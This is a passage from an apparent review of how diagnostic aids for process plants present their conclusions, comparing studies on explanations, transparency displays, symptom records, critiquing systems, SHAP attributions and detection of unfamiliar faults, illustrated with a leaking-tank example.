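| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so people who were right when the AI was wrong must have rejected its prediction. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation made people accept right predictions 4.8 percentage points more often and wrong ones 6.5 percentage points more often. The explanation was therefore more persuasive but did not make people better at spotting errors.

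Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. But the extra persuasion does more harm than good if following a wrong prediction is more than about 3.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. In the tank, accepting a wrong diagnosis could cause an overflow, while rejecting a right one might waste a few minutes, so the ratio in a plant could easily be higher.

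Xu and colleagues give an example of how the explanations misled people. The AI had classified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma. The language model, asked to explain that prediction, pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real sign of melanoma, so the explanation was plausible, but the language model was justifying a conclusion that had already been fixed. Similarly, a program asked to justify the diagnosis "inlet valve blocked" for the tank could truthfully cite the high valve command and leave out the flows.

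Explanations can also raise people's trust in a diagnostic aid without helping them judge how accurate it is. *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 30 people were each assigned to an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed anomalies in one session with explanations and one without. With explanations, they performed better, trusted the agent more and were more confident in their answers. The agent's accuracy affected their performance and confidence but had no significant effect on trust, though with about ten people at each level of accuracy, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, a rise in trust ratings after a designer adds explanations doesn't show that operators can better judge how often the aid is right.

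### When showing the reasoning makes no difference

In the experiment closest to plant maintenance, showing an automated aid's reasoning had no significant effect. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. The aid gave its own estimate in each of the 48 trials. It was wrong in 8 of them because it either used a reading that the students' instructions did not allow or gave a reading the wrong weight.

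Every student worked with four displays. One showed no reasoning, one charted how much each of five readings had contributed to the estimate, one listed if–then rules, and one showed both the chart and the rules. The display had no significant effect on how often students were right, accepted correct estimates or rejected wrong ones. It also had no significant effect on their trust, confidence, workload or speed.

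The result for wrong estimates is uncertain because each student saw only two with each display. The odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.43 times as high with the chart as when no reasoning was shown, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.6 to 3.4 times, so the chart might have helped a lot or done some harm.

The students may also have had little need for the aid's reasoning. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues had taught them to work out the answer from five readings and a table of thresholds, which were available with every display. A student could therefore reason forward from the readings and compare the result with the aid's without knowing how the aid had reached it. Explanations might help more in a plant where operators have no such method, although those operators would also be less able to judge whether an explanation was sound.

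### Understanding what the aid takes into account

Operators can make better use of an explanation if they already know how the aid works. Rook and Donnell (1993), in *Human cognition and the expert system interface*, studied people using an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They hypothesised that users with a good mental model of the system would perform better, and that diagrams of its reasoning would help more than text. They found that users need to understand well how the system reasons and to make sense of the information in its explanations. For the tank, that would mean teaching operators the aid's rule for blocked valves before they see an explanation that uses it.

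A short briefing can change how people use an aid. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg used a simplified simulation of avoiding collisions at sea. They told some participants in advance which features of the situation an imperfect aid used for its recommendations. These participants followed the aid more often and performed better. This doesn't show that the briefing helped anyone recognise bad advice, because following an aid more often will improve results whenever the aid is better than its user. A briefing for the tank could be more specific and tell operators to check the flow meter readings because the aid ignores them.

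An experiment on finding faults gives some support for using diagrams. *The presentation of knowledge and state-information for system fault diagnosis* (1996) compared ways of presenting fault trees, which set out the failures that could lead to a problem. Thirty people used a fault tree presented as a network of linked items, a more structured version of that network, or a set of if–then rules. They diagnosed faults best with the plain network. Participants also obtained readings from the system in different ways, and they preferred direct manipulation of items on the screen to menus, forms or typed commands. Designers can't assume from this preference that direct manipulation produces the best diagnoses, because the performance result concerned how the fault tree was presented. Participants also had to find the fault themselves, which is a different task from checking a diagnosis already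 on the screen.

### Reasons compared with a list of rivals

The clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study asked for information that would have helped them test a diagnosis. They wanted to see the signs that counted against it, how the symptoms followed from the disorder, how much weight the system gave to each finding, and what a typical case looked like. For about a quarter of the diagnoses, they also wanted to see alternatives. A description of a typical case would help with backward reasoning, because it lists the symptoms to expect if the diagnosis is right. The study didn't test whether meeting these requests would improve decisions.

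Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested two of these ideas in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without help. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

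| Type of help | Cases in which the model's first answer was right | Radiologists' gain over working without help |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five diagnoses | 13 of 20 | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. The result is encouraging, and the radiologists were experienced specialists, with almost 14 years of medical practice on average. However, the advice given to the three groups differed in quality as well as format. The list put the right diagnosis first in three fewer cases than the step-by-step version did, a difference of 15 percentage points. That alone could account for the 9.7-point lead that radiologists with the reasoning had over those with the list. Better advice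 explains less of their 7.2-point lead over radiologists who saw only a diagnosis, because the step-by-step version was right in just one more case than the diagnosis alone.

It is therefore too early to conclude that lists of rival diagnoses don't work. Those lists included the right answer in only 16 of the 20 cases, and the model had written them to support its first choice, ranking the others as less likely. A display for the tank could be more useful if it listed "leak" beside "blocked valve" with the one reading that would distinguish them. None of these experiments tested a list built around symptoms that distinguish the diagnoses.

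Xu and colleagues' study of 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases from photographs, seems to contradict the result for radiologists. According to Zewe's MIT account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the physicians did best when shown only the AI's prediction, and written explanations improved their accuracy least. Physicians also resisted the system's errors better than lay people did. But without the AI, their first choice had been right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much. The lay people also had an easier task, with only two possible answers, and Xu and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly.

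Some of the disagreement may come from how the explanations were produced. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning for the radiologists along with its own diagnosis. For the skin photographs, a language model wrote a justification for a prediction that a separate system had already made. An explanation written afterwards can be as fluent when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right, and it does not show the reader where the diagnosis went wrong.

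### Transparency in nuclear control rooms

Engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) explain in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*. In human factors research it means that operators can see how a system works, while in fields such as computer networking it means that people use the system without noticing it. The paper describes a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, which contributed to two fatal crashes, as deliberately designed to go unnoticed. A plant manager buying a "transparent" aid should check which sense is meant.

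Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested the visible kind of transparency with licensed crews in full-scope nuclear simulators. In two experiments, displays showed the activity of the plant's local automation, such as controllers, interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions) and protection systems. The results appeared to confirm that this helps crews perform better. The benefit did not appear in a third experiment, in which a program carried out operating procedures and separate displays showed its activity.

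For the tank, local transparency would mean showing clearly that the controller has opened the valve from 50 to 60 per cent to hold the level. This correction can otherwise hide a leak, and showing it would give the operator information about the plant itself. A panel that explains the aid's conclusion is arguably more like the displays in the third experiment, though a program that carries out procedures differs from one that only names a fault. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues, who include Jamieson, summarise the work as showing that crews performed worse but had better-calibrated trust when they saw more information about more capable automation. If so, a designer who measured only trust would have missed the poorer performance.

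Military research on explaining automation has produced similarly uneven results. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a leading model for deciding what to show people who supervise robots and software agents. Showing more information sometimes improved performance and trust, but its effects on workload were mostly weak or absent. Situation awareness improved slightly in one study and showed no effect in another, while three of the studies reported no results on it. The experiments also applied the model in different ways, so it is hard to tell which information was responsible for the effects.

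Some recent work is more favourable. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately. Letting people choose how much information they saw was no better than a fixed setting. This is a warning for designers who plan to put the evidence behind a button and leave busy operators to decide whether to open it.

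Cho and Lee designed a control room display that combines all four additions (*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, 2026). It names the most likely abnormal state and colours the plant systems that contributed most to the diagnosis. Operators can select the diagnosis to see other candidates with their confidence levels, and select any item to see its readings and trends. The display also lists the conditions for entering the matching abnormal operating procedure, marks each one true or false, and shows any faulty instruments it detects.

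The list of true and false conditions is probably the most useful part for checking a diagnosis. It includes expected symptoms that are absent, which operators can easily overlook when a display shows only the evidence in favour. The warning about faulty instruments would help with errors caused by trusting a bad sensor. However, the rival diagnoses stay hidden until the operator asks for them. Cho and Lee have not yet tested the display with operators, so its effect on wrong diagnoses is unknown.

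Tests with working operators are still rare and small. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, compared bare warnings with explained ones on a simulated control panel for a factory press. The explained warnings reportedly led to steadier trust and better awareness of the situation. But only three operators took part, they saw the same four anomalies with both displays, and the paper describes its results without giving the scores. The study can suggest what to research next, but its evidence is too weak to guide design.

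### What to put on the display

The safest addition is a few live readings that would distinguish the diagnosis from the most likely alternatives. For "inlet valve blocked", the display should show the inlet and outlet flows beside the valve command, even though the aid didn't use them. This recommendation rests mainly on the logic of diagnosis, with some support from the nuclear experiments on local automation. Showing these readings also avoids the problem with the clinicians' lists, which repeated facts that could make a diagnosis look well supported without testing it.

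Designers should show the expected value next to the actual one, so that a contradiction stands out. An operator who sees "Blocked valve: inflow should equal outflow. Now 12 in, 10 out" is less likely to open a reading without taking it in. The display should show failed predictions as prominently as those that have come true. It should also show at least one rival diagnosis and what would be different if that were the cause.

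Before an aid displays a confidence figure such as "90%", someone should check maintenance records to see whether about nine in ten of the diagnoses given that figure were right. The label should make clear what the percentage refers to, and the aid should reserve some probability for faults that aren't on its list.

Written reasons should be short and come from the process that produced the diagnosis. If a separate program writes them afterwards, operators need to know that it is explaining an answer it was given. Facts that never change, such as which instruments the aid ignores, belong in training, where operators have time to absorb them.

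Above all, designers should test a display with both right and wrong diagnoses and count how many of each people accept. Ratings of liking and trust can't replace those counts. The test also needs enough people. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, 43 per cent of the people with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. If a new display cut that to 20 per cent, an experiment with one wrong diagnosis per person would need about 60 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement, and few plants could spare 120 operators. Researchers need fewer people if each person sees several wrong diagnoses, but anyone who notices the first is likely to check the later ones more carefully, whatever the display looks like.

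## Aids that help operators test a diagnosis themselves

Some designers have built aids that leave the diagnosis to the operator, instead of adding readings, reasons or confidence figures to a diagnosis the machine has already made. These aids give operators information they lack, such as a prediction of how the plant would behave without a fault or a record of what the gauges showed an hour ago. Operators can use them to find a fault themselves or to check a diagnosis from a colleague or another program.

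Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, argued for this approach by describing a typical "consultant" program of the time. The program requests data, the user gathers them, the program offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The user therefore has to filter out the program's bad answers. Woods considered this difficult and poorly supported, and wrote that very little was known about how well people do it. Users are also responsible for the outcome, although they can only say yes or no. Woods feared that they would either always reject the machine's answer or give up their own judgement.

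Operators can decide whether to accept a machine's diagnosis by working out their own and comparing the two. Woods objected that this duplicates work when the person and the machine could each contribute something different. A second diagnosis is still a useful safeguard in a plant if it doesn't depend on the same faulty gauge, but the operator gets no help in reaching it.

Woods also drew on Alty and Coombs's studies of people seeking help from computer advisers at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought the matter over and announced a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

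### A model of the plant that operators can question

In *Aiding the operator during novel fault diagnosis*, Yoon and Hammer (1988) designed an aid for faults that the operator has never met in running the plant or in training. Operators can't recognise the symptoms of such faults, so they have to reason from how each component works. In their 1985 proposal of the same title, the aid was to work in parallel with the operator and target known weaknesses in human judgement.

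The US Army Research Office's *The Problem of Diagnostic Aiding*, a 1989 review of aids for repairing weapons, describes two of these weaknesses. People consider too few possible faults, and they fail to take in evidence against the ones they have considered. The review also reports Yoon's objection that programs with a fixed series of questions prevent users from following their own strategy and keep interrupting their reasoning.

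Yoon and Hammer's aid contains a qualitative model of the plant's components, meaning it uses directions of change and comparisons instead of exact amounts. In a qualitative mass balance for the tank, the level would rise if more liquid flowed in than out, fall if less flowed in, and otherwise stay steady. The aid can also work out how the plant would behave if the operator's hypothesis were true.

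The researchers used this model to give operators four forms of help. The right-hand column of the table shows each one for the example in which the tank is leaking 2 litres a second but the operator suspects a blocked inlet valve.

| Form of help | What the aid works out | What it might display for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | What a healthy plant would do | With more coming in than going out, the level should rise |
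| Observed behaviour | What the separate observations amount to | More has come in than gone out for 20 minutes, and the level has not moved |
| Observed against normal | Where the plant departs from healthy behaviour | The level should be rising but is steady |
| Observed against hypothesis | Where the plant departs from what the suspected fault would produce | If only the inlet valve were blocked, inflow would equal outflow at a steady level |

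None of these messages mentions a leak. The operator still has to conclude that liquid is escaping between the two meters.

In *Deep-reasoning fault diagnosis* (1988), Yoon and Hammer compared the four forms and found that two of them improved diagnostic performance by almost a factor of two: observed behaviour, and observed behaviour compared with normal. Both process the observations for the operator. A prediction of normal behaviour alone leaves the operator to combine the observations and find the mismatch.

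It is more surprising that the two did not include comparing the plant with the operator's hypothesis, because this form of help automates backward reasoning. One possible reason is that it helps only after the operator has thought of a fault worth testing, which is the hard part when the fault is new. An operator checking an aid's diagnosis already has a hypothesis on the screen, so the comparison might help them more. This is a guess, because participants in the experiment looked for faults themselves.

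Some tests are also weak when the model doesn't include amounts. Suppose the operator proposes a leak. The surplus inflow raises the level and the leak lowers it, but the model can't determine which effect is larger, so it treats a rising, steady or falling level as compatible with a leak. The model can still rule out a blocked valve, but it can't show that a leak of 2 litres a second would hold the level exactly steady.

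### A record of symptoms that have disappeared

Operators' own actions can make a symptom disappear. For example, a leak stops when they isolate the leaking pipe. Kim and colleagues built their aid for keeping track of symptoms to deal with this problem. Their simulator modelled the auxiliary feedwater system of a pressurised water reactor, with its duplicate pumps, pipes, valves and tanks. Students opened and closed valves, switched pumps on and off, and saw whether readings were rising, falling or stable.

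Each component could fail in several ways. A valve, for example, could stick open, stick closed or leak. Students had to name the failed component and how it had failed, and their answer had to explain everything they had observed. No single state of the plant contained enough information for a diagnosis, so they had to keep operating the plant to get more evidence, but each action could hide the evidence they already had.

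The aid listed the student's control actions and observations in order. Students could mark a plant state that looked important and return to its entry later through an index. The aid made no diagnosis and displayed only what the student had already seen. Kim and colleagues recorded the raw observations because they expected these to remind students of their interpretations. Asking students to put each interpretation into words would have given them more work.

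Twelve undergraduates trained for up to three hours and practised on five faults. About a week later, the researchers divided them into two groups with similar practice times and gave one group the aid. After three more practice faults, both groups diagnosed five new faults that required more than the procedures they had learned.

| Average per new fault | With the record | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
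| Time to diagnose the fault | 424 seconds | 815 seconds |
| Information-gathering actions | 12 | 35 |
| Time to notice abnormal behaviour once it appeared | 11.7 seconds | 8.7 seconds |

The first two differences were statistically significant. They also appeared on all five faults, which is reassuring because each group had only six students. The difference in noticing abnormal behaviour was not significant, so the record seems to have helped with what students did after they noticed something wrong.

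The students' choice of tests suggests how the record helped. Those without it avoided moving the plant far from the state in which they had first seen a problem, and hurried back when a test took them away. Kim and colleagues think they did this to avoid forgetting what they had seen. If so, the limits of their memory affected which tests they ran. Students with the record could mark the state and go on to other tests.

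A record could also help an operator check a diagnosis after the evidence has gone. After the tank operator has stopped the pump and shut the inlet valve, an entry from half past one that reads "inflow 12, outflow 10, level steady" still contradicts "inlet valve blocked". If the operator never looked at the outlet meter, there is no such entry, but the plant's stored trends would supply the missing readings. Kim and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Konradt in which experts diagnosing faults in computer-controlled manufacturing used historical information more often than any other strategy.

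### Supplying knowledge of the plant

Remembering every reading helps operators little if they don't know what the readings imply. In *Individual differences and the effects of an information aid*, Raaijmakers and Verduyn describe a help facility they gave to Dutch naval engineers. It made up for gaps in the engineers' knowledge of the ship's systems and removed about 70 per cent of their failures on unfamiliar faults.

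Electrical engineers did slightly better than mechanical engineers, but both groups improved by the same amount, so the help facility did more than teach one group what the other had learned in training. Formal education also made a difference in the first experiment, which had no help facility, so operators at the same plant may not all start with the same gaps.

A help facility is likely to work better for gaps in knowledge than for mistakes, unless it displays the relevant fact automatically, because operators seldom look up things they believe they already know. For example, an operator might wrongly believe that a tank's inlet meter is downstream of the inlet pipe, and so rule out a leak in the pipe when inflow exceeds outflow. A help page stating that the meter is upstream would correct the mistake, but the operator would probably not look it up.

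Sassen and colleagues used a simulated nuclear plant to test an aid that did more of the operator's work, detecting faults and inferring their causes and consequences. Operators did better with it on malfunctions that had several causes or that they had not practised.

Remembered patterns are little help with either kind, since two failures together may produce symptoms that match neither fault. A display of consequences could help by giving the operator predictions to compare with the plant's actual behavior. But the aid also named causes, which operators may have accepted without checking them.

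The Dutch engineers, Kim and colleagues' students, and Yoon and Hammer's participants also worked on unfamiliar faults. An aid that announces a diagnosis by matching symptoms to a stored list is most likely to be wrong about such faults, so helping operators test a diagnosis themselves is most promising for them.

### Evidence for and against each candidate

In hypothesis-driven support, the machine shows the evidence for and against several possible faults, and the operator chooses among them. Unlike an explained diagnosis, it doesn't select one fault and justify it. The table shows what such a display might contain for the leaking tank once the readings have settled.

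| Candidate | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve blocked | Valve command is high | Inflow exceeds outflow, but the two should be equal |
| Tank leaking | Valve command is high, and inflow exceeds outflow at a steady level | None |
| Level sensor reading low | None | Valve command should be 50%, and the local gauge should read above the displayed level |

The layout makes failed predictions easy to notice. But it could mislead an operator who only counts the entries, because the high valve command is listed as evidence for two candidates and can't help choose between them. The list may also leave out the real fault. An operator would then see evidence against every candidate, which is at least a warning that something else is wrong.

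Kim and Seong (2003), in *Strategy-Based Evaluation of Information Aids for the Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants*, tested a similar aid. They randomly divided 24 nuclear engineering graduate students into four groups and asked them to identify eight events, such as a loss of coolant or a ruptured steam generator tube, on a small reactor simulator. The first group had no aid, and the second had a display of alarms and the times they occurred. The third saw a list of possible faults, each with a certainty figure. The fourth saw the same list and could click on a fault to see its expected symptoms, which the researchers had taken from operating procedures.

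After each event, the researchers interviewed the students about how they had reached their answer. They then compared the aids separately for each way of working.

| How the students worked | Effect of listing faults with their expected symptoms |
|---|---|
| Thought of a fault, worked out its symptoms and compared them with the plant | Faster, with fewer windows opened, than each of the other three groups |
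| Matched the readings to patterns of symptoms they remembered | Faster than with a list of faults alone or with no aid |
| Recognised the fault at once, or searched the plant part by part | No significant difference |

Among the students who saw a list of faults, those whose list included expected symptoms did better, so naming candidate faults and giving each a certainty figure was not enough. The alarm display did not help students who were testing a hypothesis, although Kim and Seong had expected it to because it made information easier to gather. They suggest that thinking of faults and their symptoms takes longer than gathering readings. If so, making readings quicker to reach speeds up only the shorter part of the work.

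The results don't show that the students checked the diagnoses well. Kim and Seong measured time and the number of windows opened, and a student who accepted the top candidate without looking at the plant would score well on both. The students also chose their own way of working, and the aid may have influenced that choice. To find out whether expected symptoms help people reject a wrong candidate, an experiment would have to rank a wrong one first and count how many people accepted it.

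Cho and Lee wrote in July 2026 that AI-based diagnostic models had performed well, but that discussion of how to present the models' results to operators remained limited. Their own display lists true and false conditions, which shows operators evidence for and against a diagnosis, but it starts from the most likely diagnosis.

### Comments after the operator has answered

A critiquing system comments on a diagnosis or plan only after the person has proposed it. Woods cites early examples from medicine, including Miller's ATTENDING (1983), which critiqued a physician's plan for managing a patient. Woods says useful comments include warnings that a plan's requirements are not met, reminders of information that may be relevant, and reports of side effects.

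Suppose the tank operator enters "inlet valve blocked, open the bypass". The critic checks this against the readings and reports that a blocked valve doesn't explain why inflow exceeds outflow. It might add that opening the bypass would feed more liquid into a tank that may be leaking. If the operator had entered "leak, stop the pump and shut the inlet valve", the critic might only warn that these actions would remove the flow readings.

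With a critic, operators look at the plant before they see the machine's advice, so the advice can't bias their first reading of the evidence. They also keep practising diagnosis. In Jussupow and colleagues' study, delaying the advice did not significantly change physicians' accuracy, but the physicians received only a diagnosis, whereas a critic would point to a particular piece of evidence that operators could check.

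A critic can also be wrong, and because it comments while the operator is deciding whether to stand by a diagnosis, it could make the operator give up a correct one, as incorrect advice did with some of the novice physicians. If the critic and the operator both rely on a faulty inlet meter, the critic will not flag a wrong diagnosis, and the operator may take this as confirmation. A fair test of critiquing would therefore include cases where the critic is wrong and cases where it misses an error, and would compare the critic with an aid that gives its own diagnosis first.

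### What it costs to leave the conclusion to the operator

Working out a diagnosis takes time. Even with the record, the students in Kim and colleagues' study took an average of seven minutes per fault, while the tank's pump in the opening example would run dry in five minutes. The Army Research Office review favours aids that support the user's own reasoning, but accepts that some automatic diagnosis will remain necessary, for example when there is no skilled technician at hand, when novices would otherwise do badly, or when people are tired or short of time.

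Operators also lose the benefit of the machine's answer when it would have been right. We can estimate how much this matters. Let r be the share of faults that the machine diagnoses correctly, k the share of its wrong diagnoses for which the operator still finds the right answer, and h the share of all faults that the operator gets right without an announced answer. If operators accept every correct diagnosis, announcing the answer produces more right diagnoses overall when

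r + (1 − r) × k > h, or r > (h − k) / (1 − k)

In the first AutoCAMS experiment, students without an aid were right about 91 per cent of the time, and 57 per cent of those with an aid found the right answer when the aid was wrong. With these figures, announcing the aid's answer is better than leaving operators to make the diagnosis themselves if the aid is right more than about 79 per cent of the time. If supporting evidence raised the operators' own accuracy to 97 per cent, the aid would have to be right more than 93 per cent of the time. The AutoCAMS aid was right 18 times in 19, or about 95 per cent, so announcing its answer would be better in both cases.

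This comparison treats all errors as equally serious. It also uses one value of r for every fault, although an aid may be right about 99 per cent of familiar faults and almost none of the unfamiliar ones. A compromise would therefore be to announce a diagnosis when a stored fault accounts for all the readings, and otherwise display only the discrepancies. For the leaking tank, the aid would withhold "inlet valve blocked" and show that 2 litres a second are unaccounted for. A leak combined with a faulty inlet meter could still produce a perfect match for a blocked valve, so operators couldn't assume that every announced diagnosis was correct.

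Extra displays and questions add to the operator's workload, although some of this work may be worthwhile. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, students who had to enter the symptoms themselves took fewer wrong actions than those who received the same advice directly. But entering symptoms by hand during an alarm flood could distract the operator from something more urgent. An aid that fills in the readings automatically would save time, but operators might then lose whatever the students gained by looking them up.

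The benefit also depends on what operators already know. *Why some decision aids work and others do not* describes a computer aid that did not improve the performance of expert operators. One suggested reason is that it gave them no information they had not already learned from experience. Another is that they understood the task better than the aid's statistical model represented it. Beginners have more to gain, but they may not know what to do with a discrepancy the aid displays.

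Detailed instructions can work very well for beginners. In a 1971 study by Elliott and Joyce, cited in the Army review, high school students with 12 hours of training followed a step-by-step troubleshooting aid and did as well as or better than experienced Air Force technicians who used conventional methods. A plant manager could reasonably ask whether operators who have such instructions also need to learn to reason about faults.

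According to the same review, Nauta concluded in 1985 that training and aids based on procedures had left US Navy technicians unprepared for many of the faults they met. They replaced parts until the problem went away, and they lacked the basic knowledge to learn from the experience. The two findings are compatible, according to the review, because step-by-step aids work when they are available and accurate, and the Navy's manuals often arrived late and contained errors. Some technicians had lost confidence in the manuals and stopped using them, even though they lacked the knowledge to manage without them.

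## Checking diagnoses made by learned models and language models

Many newer diagnostic aids are classifiers, often neural networks, that are trained on records of faults and contain no rules an operator could read. Operators can still work out how the named fault would affect the plant and check for those effects, but they know less about what the diagnosis is based on.

A learned model's diagnosis may rest on a coincidence. Suppose every blocked valve in a tank's records happened in January, when the incoming liquid was cold. A model trained on those records could learn that cold liquid means a blocked valve and still do well on test data from the same records. *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems* (Li and Groth, 2026) describes two models that predict the same fault, one by following how the fault spreads through the plant and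 the other by exploiting a chance association. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish them. The training data may also come from a simulator, and Cho and Lee warn that nuclear diagnosis models can do worse in a plant whose readings differ from the simulated ones.

### Faults missing from the training data

A standard classifier gives each fault on its list a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. If o is the score for a fault, its probability is

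p = exp(o) / sum of exp(o) over all the faults on the list

If a blocked valve scores 4, a leak 1 and a low-reading sensor 0, the program gives the blocked valve 94 per cent. Scores of −4, −7 and −8 give the same result, because only the differences between scores count. The program can therefore display "inlet valve blocked, 94%" for a fault that fits none of the three descriptions well.

Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, measured how often this kind of mistake occurs. They used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant widely used to test diagnosis methods. They trained programs on normal running and 12 faults, then tested them on a fault that was not in the training data. On average, each of six existing methods for spotting unfamiliar faults mistook more than half of the unfamiliar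 samples for a known condition. Some unfamiliar faults were much easier to spot than others. Every method classified at least 91 per cent of all samples correctly when the new fault was the loss of a feed, but several fell below 60 per cent when it was a fault that the simulation lists only as "unknown".

Li and colleagues' own method accepted only 1.28 per cent of the unfamiliar samples. It sorts the training samples for each condition into groups, because the same fault looks different at different production rates. It then rejects any new sample that lies unusually far from the nearest group for its predicted condition. It wrongly rejected 1.12 per cent of the familiar samples, about as few as the other methods did. If it performed as well in a working plant, the aid could usually display "unfamiliar fault" instead of a wrong name, and the operator would know to start from the symptoms.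 But no operators took part, and almost all the tests used simulated plants, with one new fault at a time.

### What a feature attribution gives the operator

A feature attribution ranks the readings by how much each one moved the program's output. A popular method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) calculates this by running the program on mixtures of the current readings and those of a healthy plant. This table gives invented outputs for a case where the tank has its leak of 2 litres a second, the readings have settled, and the program wrongly gives "inlet valve blocked" a probability of 80 per cent.

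| Valve command | Inlet flow, litres a second | Program's probability of a blocked valve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (healthy) | 10 (healthy) | 5% |
| 60% (current) | 10 (healthy) | 90% |
| 50% (healthy) | 12 (current) | 5% |
| 60% (current) | 12 (current) | 80% |

Changing the valve command from 50 to 60 adds 85 points if the inlet flow still has its healthy value, and 75 points if the flow has already changed. SHAP averages the two, and does the same for the inlet flow:

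Valve command: ½ × (90 − 5) + ½ × (80 − 5) = +80

Inlet flow: ½ × (5 − 5) + ½ × (80 − 90) = −5

Together they account for the rise from 5 to 80 per cent. The outlet flow and the level have the same values as in a healthy plant, so replacing them with healthy values changes nothing and both score zero.

The operator would see the valve command at the top of the list, far ahead of everything else. The list describes the program correctly, and it looks reasonable because a blocked valve does raise the command. But the diagnosis is wrong. More liquid is entering than leaving while the level stands still, which is evidence against a blocked valve. Two of the three readings involved score zero because they are normal, and the third scores only −5 because the program gives it little weight.

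A symptom is an effect of the fault on the plant, whereas an attribution measures how much a reading affects the program's diagnosis. The excess inflow is a symptom of the leak but has almost no attribution. In the January example, the liquid's temperature would have a high attribution, though it is not a symptom of any fault.

Operators can therefore learn more from a strange attribution than from a sensible one. If temperature ranks highest in a diagnosis of a blocked valve, they have good reason to doubt the diagnosis, since a blocked valve doesn't cool the liquid. If the valve command ranks highest, they know that the program used one relevant reading, but they still need to check the flows.

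The mixtures can also be unrealistic. With a working valve and meter, a command of 50 per cent never gives a steady inflow of 12, so no records support the program's output in the third row. Part of the attribution therefore depends on how the program behaves in a situation the plant doesn't produce.

### Attributions for a simulated chemical plant

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a neural network that diagnoses Tennessee Eastman faults. Integrated gradients moves all the readings together in small steps from a baseline to their current values, and adds up how much each reading contributes to the change in output.

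For faults that affect the reactor, both methods picked out the same three readings: the reactor temperature, the temperature of its cooling water and the setting of the cooling water valve. The simulation has seven faults that act directly on the reactor, including a sticking cooling valve and cooling water that arrives at the wrong temperature. An operator who sees those three readings learns where in the plant to look, but not which of these faults has occurred. The attributions were more specific for some other faults, such as the loss of one of the plant's feeds, for which they pointed to the valve that controls that feed.

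The two methods ranked the readings differently for a fault in which the composition of a feed varies at random. SHAP ranked the compressor's power use first, followed by the temperature of the separator's cooling water. Integrated gradients ranked the temperature of the reactor's cooling water first, followed by its valve, and gave the compressor almost no weight. The network diagnoses this fault with 99 per cent accuracy, so the same correct diagnosis can come with two different explanations. Gravanis and colleagues think SHAP may be more informative here because the readings it ranked highest had strayed further from normal. Their argument is sensible, but an operator who sees only one list can't tell that the other method produced a different one.

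Attributions can agree with the real cause. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* (Narayan and Martin) examined simulated thruster and reaction-wheel faults in which the failed part was known, and found that SHAP and a similar method attributed the faults accurately. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (Krohling, 2025) also reports a striking match between the readings SHAP ranked highest for Tennessee Eastman and causal graphs produced by algorithms. This is weaker evidence, because Krohling first used SHAP to narrow down the readings, so the graphs were not an independent test.

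Another approach is to have a second program examine the attributions. *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* describes a method for nuclear plants that calculates how relevant each reading was to the diagnosis, then uses a second classifier to judge from the pattern whether the diagnosis is trustworthy. The operator doesn't have to interpret a long list of scores. But the second classifier also learns from examples, so an unfamiliar fault could mislead it too.

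### Following a fault through a causal graph

In a causal graph, each point is a reading or a piece of equipment, and an arrow means that one thing affects another. For the tank, arrows run from the valve command to the inlet flow, from the inlet flow to the level, and from the level through the sensor and controller back to the valve command.

In this graph, a leak first changes the level, and a blocked valve first changes the inlet flow. Both changes lead round the loop to a higher valve command, but the inlet flow settles at 12 with the leak and at 10 with the blockage. A display that draws the path for "inlet valve blocked" lets the operator test each step, and the inlet meter reading contradicts that diagnosis. The attribution list contained the same reading but no prediction to compare it with.

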